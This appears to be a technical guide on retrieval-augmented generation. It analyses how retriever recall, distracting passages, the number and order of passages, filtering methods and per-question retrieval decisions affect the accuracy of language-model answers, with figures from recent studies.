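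Suppose r is 0.7, a₁ is 0.9 and a₀ is 0.2. Accuracy is then 0.63 + 0.06 = 69%. The reader gets the other 31% of questions wrong, 24% because the evidence was missing and 7% despite having it. Raising r by 10 percentage points would raise accuracy by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 7 points.

That forecast assumes that a₁ and a₀ stay the same when the retriever changes, but they may not. The questions a better retriever newly covers may be harder to answer, and its remaining mistakes tend to be more distracting. The forecast is therefore a rough estimate, and the developer should measure both accuracies again after the change.

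Von Däniken and colleagues extend the formula by splitting each accuracy into the chance that the reader answers and the chance that its answer is correct. The table compares two of their readers on Natural Questions, with a retriever that found the evidence for 34.7% of the questions. The share of wrong answers is calculated from their figures.

| | Apertus 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines when evidence is missing | 3.9% | 51.3% |
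| Declines when evidence is present | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| Correct when it answers without evidence | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| Correct when it answers with evidence | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| All questions: correct | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| All questions: declined | 2.8% | 35.5% |
| All questions: wrong | 73.3% | 40.2% |

For Qwen3.5, a₁ is 0.940 × 0.494 = 0.464 and a₀ is 0.487 × 0.256 = 0.125, which gives the overall accuracy of 24.3%. The two readers are equally accurate, but Apertus gives nearly twice as many wrong answers because it rarely declines to answer. The researchers required answers to match the reference exactly, so these figures probably understate both readers' accuracy.

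### Why errors fall on particular questions

A retriever normally returns the same passages for the same question. If it misses the evidence for a question about a rare illness, everyone who asks it gets an answer produced without that evidence. Low macro-recall therefore tends to mean that some questions fail nearly every time, while others are hardly affected.

In the earlier four-question example, the retriever's recall was 0.9 for A, 0 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. Suppose one relevant passage is enough to answer each question, and a₁ and a₀ are again 0.9 and 0.2. The reader then has a 90% chance of answering each of A and C correctly, but only a 20% chance for each of B and D. Average accuracy is 55%, and B and D account for 89% of the errors. A developer who put the micro-recall of 0.76 into the formula would expect 73% accuracy and have no reason to look at B and D.

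Retrieval errors can accumulate when a question needs several facts. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) generated questions that need one to four facts from company reports, US law, patents or Wikipedia. In the company reports, which repeat much of their wording, a strong retriever found everything needed for 90.1% of the one-fact questions but only 8.5% of the four-fact ones. With Wikipedia, it found everything for 66.4% of the four-fact questions. In the repetitive collections, near-copies of one fact fill the top 10 results and leave no room for the others.

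Obscure subjects are another. Models also know less about them, so a₀ tends to be lowest where the retriever misses the most.

### Is the retriever or the reader to blame?

In an early study, *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) examined whether the retriever or the reader was more to blame for wrong answers. They used 340 science questions that require combining several statements, with distracting statements mixed in. The retriever, Contriever, returned exactly as many statements as each question needed, but it missed at least one necessary statement for nearly 85% of the questions. The reader, Flan-T5, answered 19% of these questions correctly, compared with 34% when nothing was missing. The researchers concluded that the retriever was more to blame.

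The decomposition is less clear-cut here. Overall accuracy was about 0.15 × 34% + 0.85 × 19% = 21%. A perfect retriever would have raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points if the reader had stayed at 34%. A reader that was always right when it had all the evidence would have raised it by about 10. Neither improvement would have fixed most of the errors, because most of the questions needed both a better retriever and a better reader. When errors can't be blamed on one component, it is more useful to estimate how much each repair would gain.

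Newer results differ by task. With GPT-5 Mini as the reader, Cho and Lee found far higher accuracy when the retriever found all the evidence than when it missed some, so retrieval was the main limit. In *NitiBench* (Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues, 2025), however, every model tested did poorly on real Thai tax cases even with the correct legal texts in the prompt, so a better retriever could not have solved the problem.

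### When retrieval loses more than it gains

The decomposition compares questions with and without evidence, but it doesn't show whether the system would have done better without retrieval. To find that out, developers also need to know which questions the model can answer unaided. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) first ran each model without passages, then labelled the questions it answered correctly "known" and the rest "unknown". Retrieval can only lower a model's accuracy on its known questions and raise it on its unknown ones.

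The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Pandey's main results cover the 756 for which some passage in the collection contained the answer. With retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 8.0% of its unknown questions correctly, but its accuracy on its known questions fell from 100% to 48.8%, a loss of 51.2 percentage points. The known questions made up 18.5% of the total, so the net effect was

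0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 percentage points.

More generally, if k is the share of known questions, g the gain on unknown questions and l the loss on known ones, retrieval breaks even when (1 − k) × g = k × l. Solving for k gives

k = g / (g + l).

For the 7B model, the break-even share is 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2) = 13.5%. Retrieval lowers accuracy if the model already knows more than that share of the answers. With oracle retrieval, the gain rises from 8.0 to 14.6 points and the loss falls from 51.2 to 41.6, so the break-even share rises to 26%. The break-even shares in the table are calculated from Pandey's figures in the same way.

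| Model and retrieval | Known questions | Gain on unknown | Loss on known | Net effect | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 9.0% | 4.6 | 64.0 | −1.6 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 13.6% | 6.2 | 53.6 | −1.9 | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 18.5% | 8.0 | 51.2 | −3.0 | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, oracle | 18.5% | 14.6 | 41.6 | +4.2 | 26.0% |

The break-even share also depends on what users ask about. If most of them ask about famous people, k may be well above that share, while for questions about a company's private manuals, k will be close to zero and retrieval will almost always help.

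Pandey concludes that the main problem for small models is using passages, and that finding better ones matters less. The evidence that they struggle to use passages is strong. Even with oracle retrieval, the 7B model failed on 85% of the questions it didn't already know the answer to. In about 61% of its failures with oracle retrieval, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, the 3B model picked out the actor Liam Neeson instead of Steven Spielberg. But oracle retrieval turned the 7B model's net loss into a net gain, so retrieval quality matters a great deal in deciding whether to use retrieval.

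The size of these effects may not carry over to other systems, for several reasons:

- The Qwen models were small and compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Llama-3.1-8B without this compression also did worse with retrieval, though, falling from 24.0% to 17.5% on 200 questions.
- The grading required an exact match. It marked "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" as wrong because of the extra words. Looser grading would raise the 7B model's oracle result on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. If passages make a model's answers wordier, some of the apparent loss on known questions is also a matter of format.
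- The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages contained the answer for just 16.3% of questions. That average includes a set about obscure subjects, for which the retriever found nothing and which Pandey left out of the main results. For the two sets in the main results, the average is 24.5%. The ordinary condition thus mostly shows what happens when the evidence is missing.
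- A passage counted as oracle evidence if it contained the answer's words, even if it mentioned them only in passing. Some oracle failures may therefore be cases in which the reader lacked the evidence.

The default prompt told the models to answer from the passages, which could have caused some of the losses. Pandey tested this on the 3B model with 200 questions. Letting the model fall back on its own knowledge raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without retrieval.

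The result is very different with a stronger reader and a better retriever. Cho and Lee found that retrieval raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 73.7% to 80.8% on the Wikipedia questions and from 25.0% to 58.4% on the patent questions. The gain was largest where the model knew least, as the break-even formula predicts. Yet when the retriever did not find all the evidence for a question whose answer GPT-5 Mini knew, the model answered correctly only 9.6% of the time on the Wikipedia set and about half the time on the others. Retrieval helped overall because the retriever usually found the Wikipedia evidence and the model knew relatively few of the answers in the specialist collections.

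Changing how a system uses passages can also improve one of these effects while worsening the other. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark that splits questions in the same way, found that some retrieval methods kept more of the answers a model could already give but added fewer new ones.

The same comparison can apply to a single question. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) proposes searching only if the probability of finding the evidence, multiplied by the probability of then answering correctly, exceeds the probability of answering correctly without searching. This rule assumes that every failed search leads to a wrong answer. The full decomposition adds the chance of a correct answer after a failed search, which matters for models that still use their own knowledge when the retrieved text lacks the evidence.

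### Medical questions, stage by stage

Accuracy on short questions is a poor guide to the quality of answers that need many facts. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) traced such facts from the search results to the finished answer. The study used 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question both without retrieved passages and with the top 16. Each question had a list of must-have statements, the facts an adequate answer needs, for a total of 1,924. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

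The first losses came from retrieval. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered an average of 40.7% of the must-have statements, with much lower coverage for the exam questions (27.8%) than for the patients' questions (53.6%). An exam question describes a case, and the facts that settle the diagnosis may not resemble that description. A search for whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

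The models left out more evidence when they chose what to cite. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages available to it, and 41.3% of the passages it cited were relevant. For Llama, the figures were 27.4% and 43.0%. The cited passages covered only 30.6% of the must-have statements for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama. Some references, including 34.5% of Llama's, did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers looked up a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of them.

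The finished answers were slightly worse with retrieval. The share of answers without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of must-have statements covered fell by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.3 points for Llama. The exact size of GPT-4o's six-point drop in error-free answers is uncertain, because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual.

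Kim and colleagues then grouped the must-have statements by what had happened to their evidence. The table shows how fully the answers covered the statements in each group, without and with retrieval.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

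When the passages lacked the evidence, the models left out facts they had included when given no passages. This is a partial form of needless refusal, and it is harder to notice because the answer still reads well. Citing irrelevant passages was also associated with more errors. Of Llama's statements that cited a relevant passage, 94.0% were factual, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% and 95.2%. These associations may not be causal, because a model may cite irrelevant passages more often on topics it knows less about.

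Later tests on other questions showed that retrieval can hurt newer models more. On five sets of medical exam and research questions, ordinary retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 2.6. On published clinical cases, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that stronger models already know most of what these collections contain, so retrieval has little to add and can still mislead them. This explanation fits the break-even calculation, in which a net loss is more likely when the model can already answer a larger share of the questions. It does not apply to new guidelines or a patient's own records, which no model could have learned in training.

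The researchers also tried to repair the two weak stages by rewriting the search queries and filtering out irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested did better with the repaired system than with ordinary retrieval. GPT-5.4 still did about one point worse than with no retrieval, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Fixed retrieval against no retrieval

A comparison from October 2026 shows many needless refusals. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers. They tested it on 199 multiple-choice questions about biology papers, all of which were in the collection. As a baseline, three open models answered with no passages and then with a fixed set of the top five documents. The table gives the number of questions with each result, calculated from the reported percentages.

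| Model | Condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No passages | 67 | 79 | 53 |
| | Top five | 25 | 25 | 149 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No passages | 77 | 114 | 8 |
| | Top five | 42 | 58 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | No passages | 81 | 87 | 31 |
| | Top five | 20 | 5 | 174 |

Fixed retrieval lowered accuracy by 21, 18 and 31 percentage points, respectively. Fischer and colleagues explain that the Qwen models treated the retrieved text as authoritative and gave no answer when it lacked the requested detail, although without passages they would have tried and sometimes succeeded. The gpt-oss model mostly failed by ending its turn without a final answer, which it did on 162 questions. The researchers did not adapt the prompts to each model, so this failure may be due more to a mismatch between prompt and model than to the passages.

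The retrieved documents were abstracts, which often leave out the specific value or method needed to answer a question, so the model might not have received the evidence even when the search found the right paper. The result is a strong warning against supplying only a few abstracts, but it applies less to systems that retrieve passages from the full text. Guessing also succeeds more often on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, which favours the condition without passages.

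Accuracy scores a refusal and a wrong answer the same, but the comparison between models with and without passages changes if wrong answers are worse. If a correct answer is worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −c, Qwen3.6 scores 67 − 79c without passages and 25 − 25c with them. These scores are equal when c is 0.78. The equivalent value is 0.63 for Qwen3.8 and 0.74 for gpt-oss. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, fixed retrieval scores higher for all three models, despite its much lower accuracy.

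## Choosing which passages to supply and how many

A developer can often reduce distraction by changing the text the reader model receives, without modifying the model itself. The simplest setting to change is k, the number of passages. Raising k improves recall but lowers precision, so each extra passage may supply missing evidence or distract the model.

Let q be the probability that the next passage contains evidence the reader still lacks. Let g be the accuracy gained if it does, and h the accuracy lost if it does not. Adding the passage helps on average when q × g > (1 − q) × h, which is the same as

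q > h / (g + h).

Suppose that supplying missing evidence raises accuracy by 50 percentage points and adding a distractor lowers it by 3. Adding the next passage then raises expected accuracy if q, the probability that it contains the missing evidence, is above 3/53, or about 6%. Retrievers put the best matches first, so q usually falls further down the ranking. Accuracy should therefore rise at first and then fall as k, the number of passages, grows.

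### Where accuracy peaks

*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) measured this curve on ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions that each have several correct short answers. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B with passages from ColBERT, a neural retriever. Citation precision is the share of the model's citations that its statements need for support.

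| Passages supplied | Recall | Correct short answers given | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27.3% | – |
| 1 | 9.8% | 32.2% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 41.6% | 57.0% |
| 20 | 55.3% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 36.1% | 28.7% |
| Gold passages only | 100% | 50.7% | 62.3% |

The differences in accuracy between 5, 10 and 20 passages are within the margin of error, but the drop at 100 exceeds it. With 100 passages, the prompt contained three quarters of the gold passages, yet the answers were worse than with 10. Citation precision fell from the first increase in the number of passages, so a system whose users check the sources may need fewer passages than accuracy alone would suggest.

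A very small k can also reduce accuracy. The median gold passage ranked between 7th and 13th, depending on the retriever and the question set, so a cutoff at five would exclude more than half of the gold passages. On Natural Questions with another retriever, supplying a single passage lowered Mistral's accuracy from 46.7% without retrieval to 37.9%. Mistral needed four passages to beat its score without retrieval, and its accuracy was highest, at 61.1%, with 20 passages, of the values tested.

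*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall with models that accept much longer prompts. It compares BM25 with e5, a stronger neural retriever, on Natural Questions. The top 40 passages had a recall of 0.90 with e5 and 0.73 with BM25. As passages were added, the accuracy of all four models rose with e5 and then fell sharply or levelled off, whereas with BM25 it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. Gemma-2-9B stayed below 55% with 40 passages from e5, so it failed many questions even when its prompt contained a relevant passage.

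A stronger retriever finds the evidence sooner, so later passages add less. The irrelevant passages it returns are also more misleading. To isolate this second effect, Jin and colleagues kept one gold passage in the prompt and added growing numbers of irrelevant ones from different sources. Irrelevant passages retrieved by e5 lowered accuracy more than those retrieved by BM25 or chosen at random. Gemini-1.5-Pro performed well with random passages but not with hard distractors, so prompt length alone cannot explain its drop in accuracy.

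These readers date from 2024 or earlier, and in Cao and colleagues' tests most models still improved as the number of passages grew. No single number of passages suits every system, so a developer can try several values on real questions, choose the smallest one after which accuracy stops rising, and repeat the test whenever the retriever or reader changes.

Developers who need a large k can also change the order of the passages. Models often make better use of text at the beginning and end of a long prompt than of text in the middle. Jin and colleagues therefore put the highest-ranked passage first, the second-highest last, the third-highest second, and so on. The passage ranked i goes to position

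(i + 1)/2 if i is odd, and k + 1 − i/2 if i is even.

Five passages would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. This order made almost no difference when there were few passages, but it consistently helped Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B when there were many. Reordering takes almost no computation and discards no evidence. The best order differs between models, so it still needs testing on the model in use.

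### The first hard distractors do the most damage

The passage-count curve mixes two changes, because a larger k both lengthens the prompt and adds distractors. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) separated them by fixing prompt length and varying the share of hard distractors. Each prompt contained one gold passage. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that BM25 retrieved for the question, excluding any that GPT-4o mini judged to contain the answer. The remaining space held either random Wikipedia passages or repetitions of a filler text beginning "The grass is green."

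The experiments covered four models and four question sets, with 200 questions per condition and prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with the filler text.

| Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen3-Next-80B, 128,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 89.0% |
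| 5% | 76.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 89.5% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

In the long prompt, Llama's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, and the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 14.5 of those points, or 58%. If every distractor did equal harm, that share would be 10%. (The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy tables give 58% for Llama and 63% for Qwen2.5.) The share varies a lot between settings. On TriviaQA, it was 82% for Qwen2.5-7B and 32% for the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

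In a prompt of 128,000 tokens, which holds about 1,000 of these passages, the "first drop" of 10% is about 100 hard distractors, more passages than most RAG systems supply in total. With 4,000 tokens, or about 30 passages, Llama lost nothing when 10% of the distractors were hard and only 6.5 points when all of them were. The steep early loss therefore matters mainly for research agents and other systems that collect very long contexts.

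### Why the loss comes early

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with the softmax function. An attention head's weight on the gold passage is the total of that passage's exponentiated scores divided by the total for the whole prompt. Dividing both by the gold passage's total gives

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where p is the share of the distractor space that hard distractors fill. The 1 in the denominator is the gold passage itself. The weaker text would have a total weight of a, relative to the gold passage, if it filled all the distractor space, and hard distractors would have a weight of b. The question and instructions contribute c.

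If a distractor's scores are lower than the gold passage's by Δ, each of its tokens has e^(−Δ) times the weight of a gold token. The paper therefore sets a = T·e^(−Δₑ) for the weaker text and b = T·e^(−Δₕ) for hard distractors, where T is the number of distractor tokens and Δₑ and Δₕ are the respective score gaps. If the gold passage has several tokens, T should be divided by that number, which leaves b/a unchanged. Hard distractors score closer to the gold passage, so b is larger than a.

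Suppose a = 1, b = 20 and c = 0.

| p | Denominator | Attention on the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 + 2 = 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 10 = 11.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 + 0 + 20 = 21 | 0.05 |

The first 10% of hard distractors causes 54% of the total fall in attention on the gold passage. The slope of the curve is −(b − a)/D², where D is the denominator, so the curve becomes about 110 times flatter as D grows from 2 to 21. Partial filtering therefore helps little when hard distractors fill the prompt. Replacing half of them with weak text raises attention on the gold passage only from 0.05 to 0.09.

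To check the assumption that b is much larger than a, the researchers measured attention scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that attend most to gold passages. Hard distractors scored an average of 5.83 higher than filler text, so a hard-distractor token had about e^5.83, or 340, times the weight of a filler token. At that ratio, hard distractors receive 97% of the total distractor weight when they fill 10% of the space. However, the filler was a repeated text, and ordinary irrelevant passages would probably receive more weight. The formula also describes attention rather than accuracy, which need not fall in proportion.

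Lowering the softmax temperature concentrates attention on the highest scores, but it made Llama less accurate at every proportion of hard distractors tested, probably because the model was trained at the normal temperature.

### Does removing distractors help?

A filter removes passages without replacing them, so it also shortens the prompt. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these two effects with two prompts of 131,000 tokens. The distractor text in the first was 80% hard and 20% random, and they removed hard distractors step by step until 27,000 tokens remained and the hard share was 3%. The second started with 20% hard and 80% random, and they removed random passages until the hard share was 97%.

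Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both cases until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens. The prompt with almost no hard distractors did clearly better only at 27,000 tokens. In a further test, the researchers removed both kinds of text while holding the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the prompts shrank, and the share of hard distractors made little difference.

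Most of the benefit of filtering therefore came from shortening the input, and selectively removing hard distractors mattered only when almost none were left. The experiment does not show how low their share must fall before this matters, because the share dropped from 44% to 3% in a single step. Shortening a prompt without changing the mix of passages also removes many hard distractors. In the formula, a and b both shrink with T, so attention on the gold passage rises.

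On Natural Questions with only hard distractors, Llama's accuracy fell from 82.5% at 4,000 tokens to 73.5% at 32,000 and 62.0% at 128,000. Cutting the number of passages is a sensible first step for any system with very long prompts. However, these prompts always included the gold passage. The paper's advice to put precision before recall is riskier in a working system, where a strict cutoff can also remove the evidence.

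### Can random passages help?

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), an influential paper, reached the opposite conclusion about one kind of irrelevant text, reporting that adding random passages could raise accuracy by up to 35%. In one example, the question was who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and the gold passage said that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. Llama-2-7B answered "Han Solo" when given only the gold passage, but "Lando Calrissian" after the researchers added random passages.

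The effect of adding random passages depended on the model and on where the gold passage was placed. With the gold passage next to the question, 14 random passages raised Llama-2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%, and four raised MPT-7B's from 21.5% to 29.3%, but Falcon-7B's accuracy fell. With the gold passage farthest from the question, four random passages lowered Llama-2's accuracy to 31.1%. Hard distractors lowered accuracy even when the gold passage was next to the question, and a single one lowered Llama-2's to 42.8%.

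The 35% is a relative gain from a more realistic test that combined random passages with the retriever's results. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama-2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, an absolute gain of less than 7 percentage points. Reddit posts and strings of random words helped too. The researchers suggested that a model may sometimes concentrate its attention too narrowly, and that extra text spreads it out. When they added random passages to the gold one, the entropy of the attention scores, which is higher when attention is more spread out, roughly tripled. They did not consider this explanation definitive.

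Leto and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of adding irrelevant passages. They added five to the gold passages for ASQA, drawing them from one of ten bands of similarity to the question at a time, and accuracy fell for every band. But they put the added passages between the gold passages and the question. Cuconasu and colleagues had also found losses with that arrangement in three of their four models, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

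*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026), a later replication, identified a more likely cause. The original prompt told the reader model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain one, and the software cut off every response after 15 tokens. The replication reproduced the gain under these conditions. It then used each model's proper chat format, raised the cutoff to 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the NO-RES option from the prompt. The table shows accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages added before it.

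| Model | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

Random passages had seemed useful because they partly relieved faults that the original prompt had caused. Llama-3's huge gain under that prompt had little to do with better reading. Given only the gold passage, it often produced blanks followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)" instead of an answer, and adding random passages made this less common. When the researchers gave Llama-2 the chat format but kept the 15-token limit, it often began with "Here is the answer for doc" and ran out of tokens.

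Random passages still helped slightly in one case. With another instruction, which allowed the reply "Unsure about answer", they raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.4%. The replication also tested its revised prompts only with a gold passage present, so the gain from adding random passages to ordinary search results has not been checked in the same way. Even so, the evidence favours fixing the prompt and leaving random passages out. In very long prompts, random passages can greatly reduce accuracy. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.0% with filler text and 44.5% with random Wikipedia passages.

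### Four ways to select passages

Most systems retrieve a set of passages and supply only some of them to the model. Selection methods differ in how much of the text they examine and in the kind of evidence they tend to leave out.

| Method | Procedure | Cost per question | How it can lose evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | Drop passages whose retrieval score is below a cutoff | Almost none | Evidence in different words from the question scores low |
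| Reranking | A second model scores each candidate together with the question, and the top few go to the reader | One run of a small model per candidate | Several passages with the same fact push out a different fact |
| Judging usefulness | A language model decides whether each passage would help answer the question | One or more language-model calls per candidate | A passage that helps only in combination with another looks useless |
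| Set selection | A language model reads the candidates together and chooses a group that covers the question | One long call | The model overlooks part of what the question requires |

A threshold allows k to vary, so a question with no good match can receive no passages at all, but hard distractors often score highly too. BM25 scores also add up over the words in a question, so a cutoff that suits short questions may be too low for long ones. Raw scores are also weak predictors of whether retrieval will help. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) compared several statistics of the scores, such as their average and spread, with the actual change in answer quality and found correlations from about −0.06 to 0.21. The paper did not test cutoffs for single passages, so this is only indirect evidence against thresholds.

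Rerankers can detect more than most neural retrievers because they process the question and passage together instead of encoding them separately. Reranking 100 candidates takes 100 model runs, though these can happen in parallel. Approximate search can save some computing at the retrieval stage. Leto and colleagues found that a search returning 70% of the true nearest passages lowered recall of the gold passages only from 38.7% to 36.1% on ASQA. A reranker still scores passages one at a time, so it can reduce the coverage of subtopics, as in Samuel and colleagues' test. The distractors it keeps also tend to be especially misleading.

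Judging a passage's usefulness means asking whether it helps answer the question, rather than whether it is on topic. The passage about Robert is on topic but doesn't help. *MAIN-RAG* (2025) assigns this filtering to several language-model agents, on the grounds that readers often fail to reject irrelevant content themselves. Kim and colleagues' repaired medical system filtered out irrelevant passages, but it also rewrote the search queries, so the filter's own contribution is unclear. Filters also make mistakes, and one with an error rate per passage similar to GPT-4o mini's in von Däniken and colleagues' test would let through one or two of nine distractors.

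Set selection is the only one of these methods that compares the passages with each other. If the user asks whether Lincoln was older than his wife, a reranker may put five passages about his birth at the top, while a set selector can take one about him and one about her. SETR, a method from 2025, has a language model work out what information the question requires and then choose passages that together provide it. Its developers reported that it led to more correct answers than rerankers did on questions that need several pieces of evidence. The method should help most with repetitive collections such as company reports, where Cho and Lee found near-copies filling the top results. However, removing duplicates can leave only one passage for a given fact, so the reader has no other to rely on if it misreads that one.

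None of these methods can recover evidence that the first search missed, and each can delete evidence that the search found. Suppose the reader's accuracy is a₁ with the unfiltered passages, a_f with filtered passages that still include the evidence, and a₀ without the evidence. If the filter keeps the evidence with probability t, it improves accuracy only when

t > (a₁ − a₀) / (a_f − a₀).

For example, if filtering would raise accuracy from 70% to 80% when it keeps the evidence, and the reader model gets 20% right without the evidence, the filter has to keep it in at least 83% of cases to avoid lowering overall accuracy. If a question needs three passages and the errors are independent, the filter has to keep each one about 94% of the time. A developer can measure this rate by running the filter on questions with known gold passages, and should measure it separately for questions that need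 several passages.

### The argument that small filters must fail

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that small models cannot filter noise reliably, however well developers train them. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To recognise that "exhausted" is relevant, a model has to consider at least three pieces of text at once, because it must connect the word with both Bob and the question about how he feels.

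An attention layer compares tokens in pairs, so it can handle a three-way relationship only if earlier layers have already combined some of the information, for example by recording at "exhausted" that the word describes Bob. A token's vector can hold at most m × p bits, where m is the number of entries and p the precision of each. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Sanford and colleagues to argue that, for this kind of three-way matching, at least one of the network's width, depth, vector size or precision has to grow as a power of the input length. They conclude that, because retrievers and rerankers are small, some irrelevant passages will always get through and the reader model has to deal with them.

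The argument plausibly explains why filtering is harder than matching topics, but it does not show that small filters must fail in practice. The requirement it describes grows with input length, but the argument does not identify the length at which a particular reranker starts to fail, and a reranker usually reads one short passage at a time. It also does not explain why a network with 32 layers should succeed where one with 12 or 24 cannot. The experiments do not settle the question because they test a new way to fine-tune the reader and do not compare rerankers or filters of different sizes.

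The paper does provide evidence for a simpler measure based on similar reasoning, which is to put the question before the passages. In most language models, a token can use only the text before it, so if the passages come first, the model has to process them without access to the question. The researchers tested both orders with six models on five question sets, using gold passages mixed with three retrieved distractors. Putting the question first gave better results in 27 of the 30 comparisons. On Natural Questions, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.3% to 61.2%, though Qwen2.5-7B did not benefit there. Developers can make this change without discarding any passages.

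### Deciding whether to retrieve at all

For questions the reader can answer unaided, the best number of passages may be zero. Dado and colleagues investigated how well a system can predict this for each question. They define the gain from retrieval as

gain = log( (Q₁ + ε) / (Q₀ + ε) ),

where Q₁ is the quality of the answer with retrieved passages, Q₀ is the quality without them, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Quality is a score for how well the answer matches the reference answer in meaning. Because the gain is a ratio, an improvement from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1.0.

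The researchers tested Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B with two retrievers, three question sets and three measures of quality. For Falcon3 with BM25, retrieval improved the average answer quality on every question set, but it made the answer worse for more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions. The table shows how strongly different predictions of the gain from retrieval correlated with the actual gain, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

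| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Word statistics of the question | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Retrieval scores | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Question and passages, read by a small trained model | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The reader's internal state, before it writes an answer | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and both finished answers, read by a small trained model | 0.45 to 0.89 |

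Predictions made with more information are more accurate but come later. Only the word statistics are available before the search, and they are almost useless. The best predictor works only after the system has searched and written both answers, so it can choose the better answer but saves no computing.

The predictor based on the internal state runs the reader once on the question alone and once on the question with five passages, then estimates the quality of both answers from the final hidden states. The system still has to search, but it writes only one answer. Developers need access to the model's internals and thousands of training questions with reference answers (the study used 24,000 from each question set). Even this method's highest correlation, 0.61, explains only about 37% of the variation in gain, so many individual decisions will be wrong.

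Dado and colleagues report that deciding for each question whether to retrieve gave better answers overall than always retrieving. The word statistics contain no information about what the reader knows, so their failure does not rule out deciding before searching. A developer can also decide by question type, skipping retrieval only for types where the reader's unaided accuracy exceeds the break-even share.

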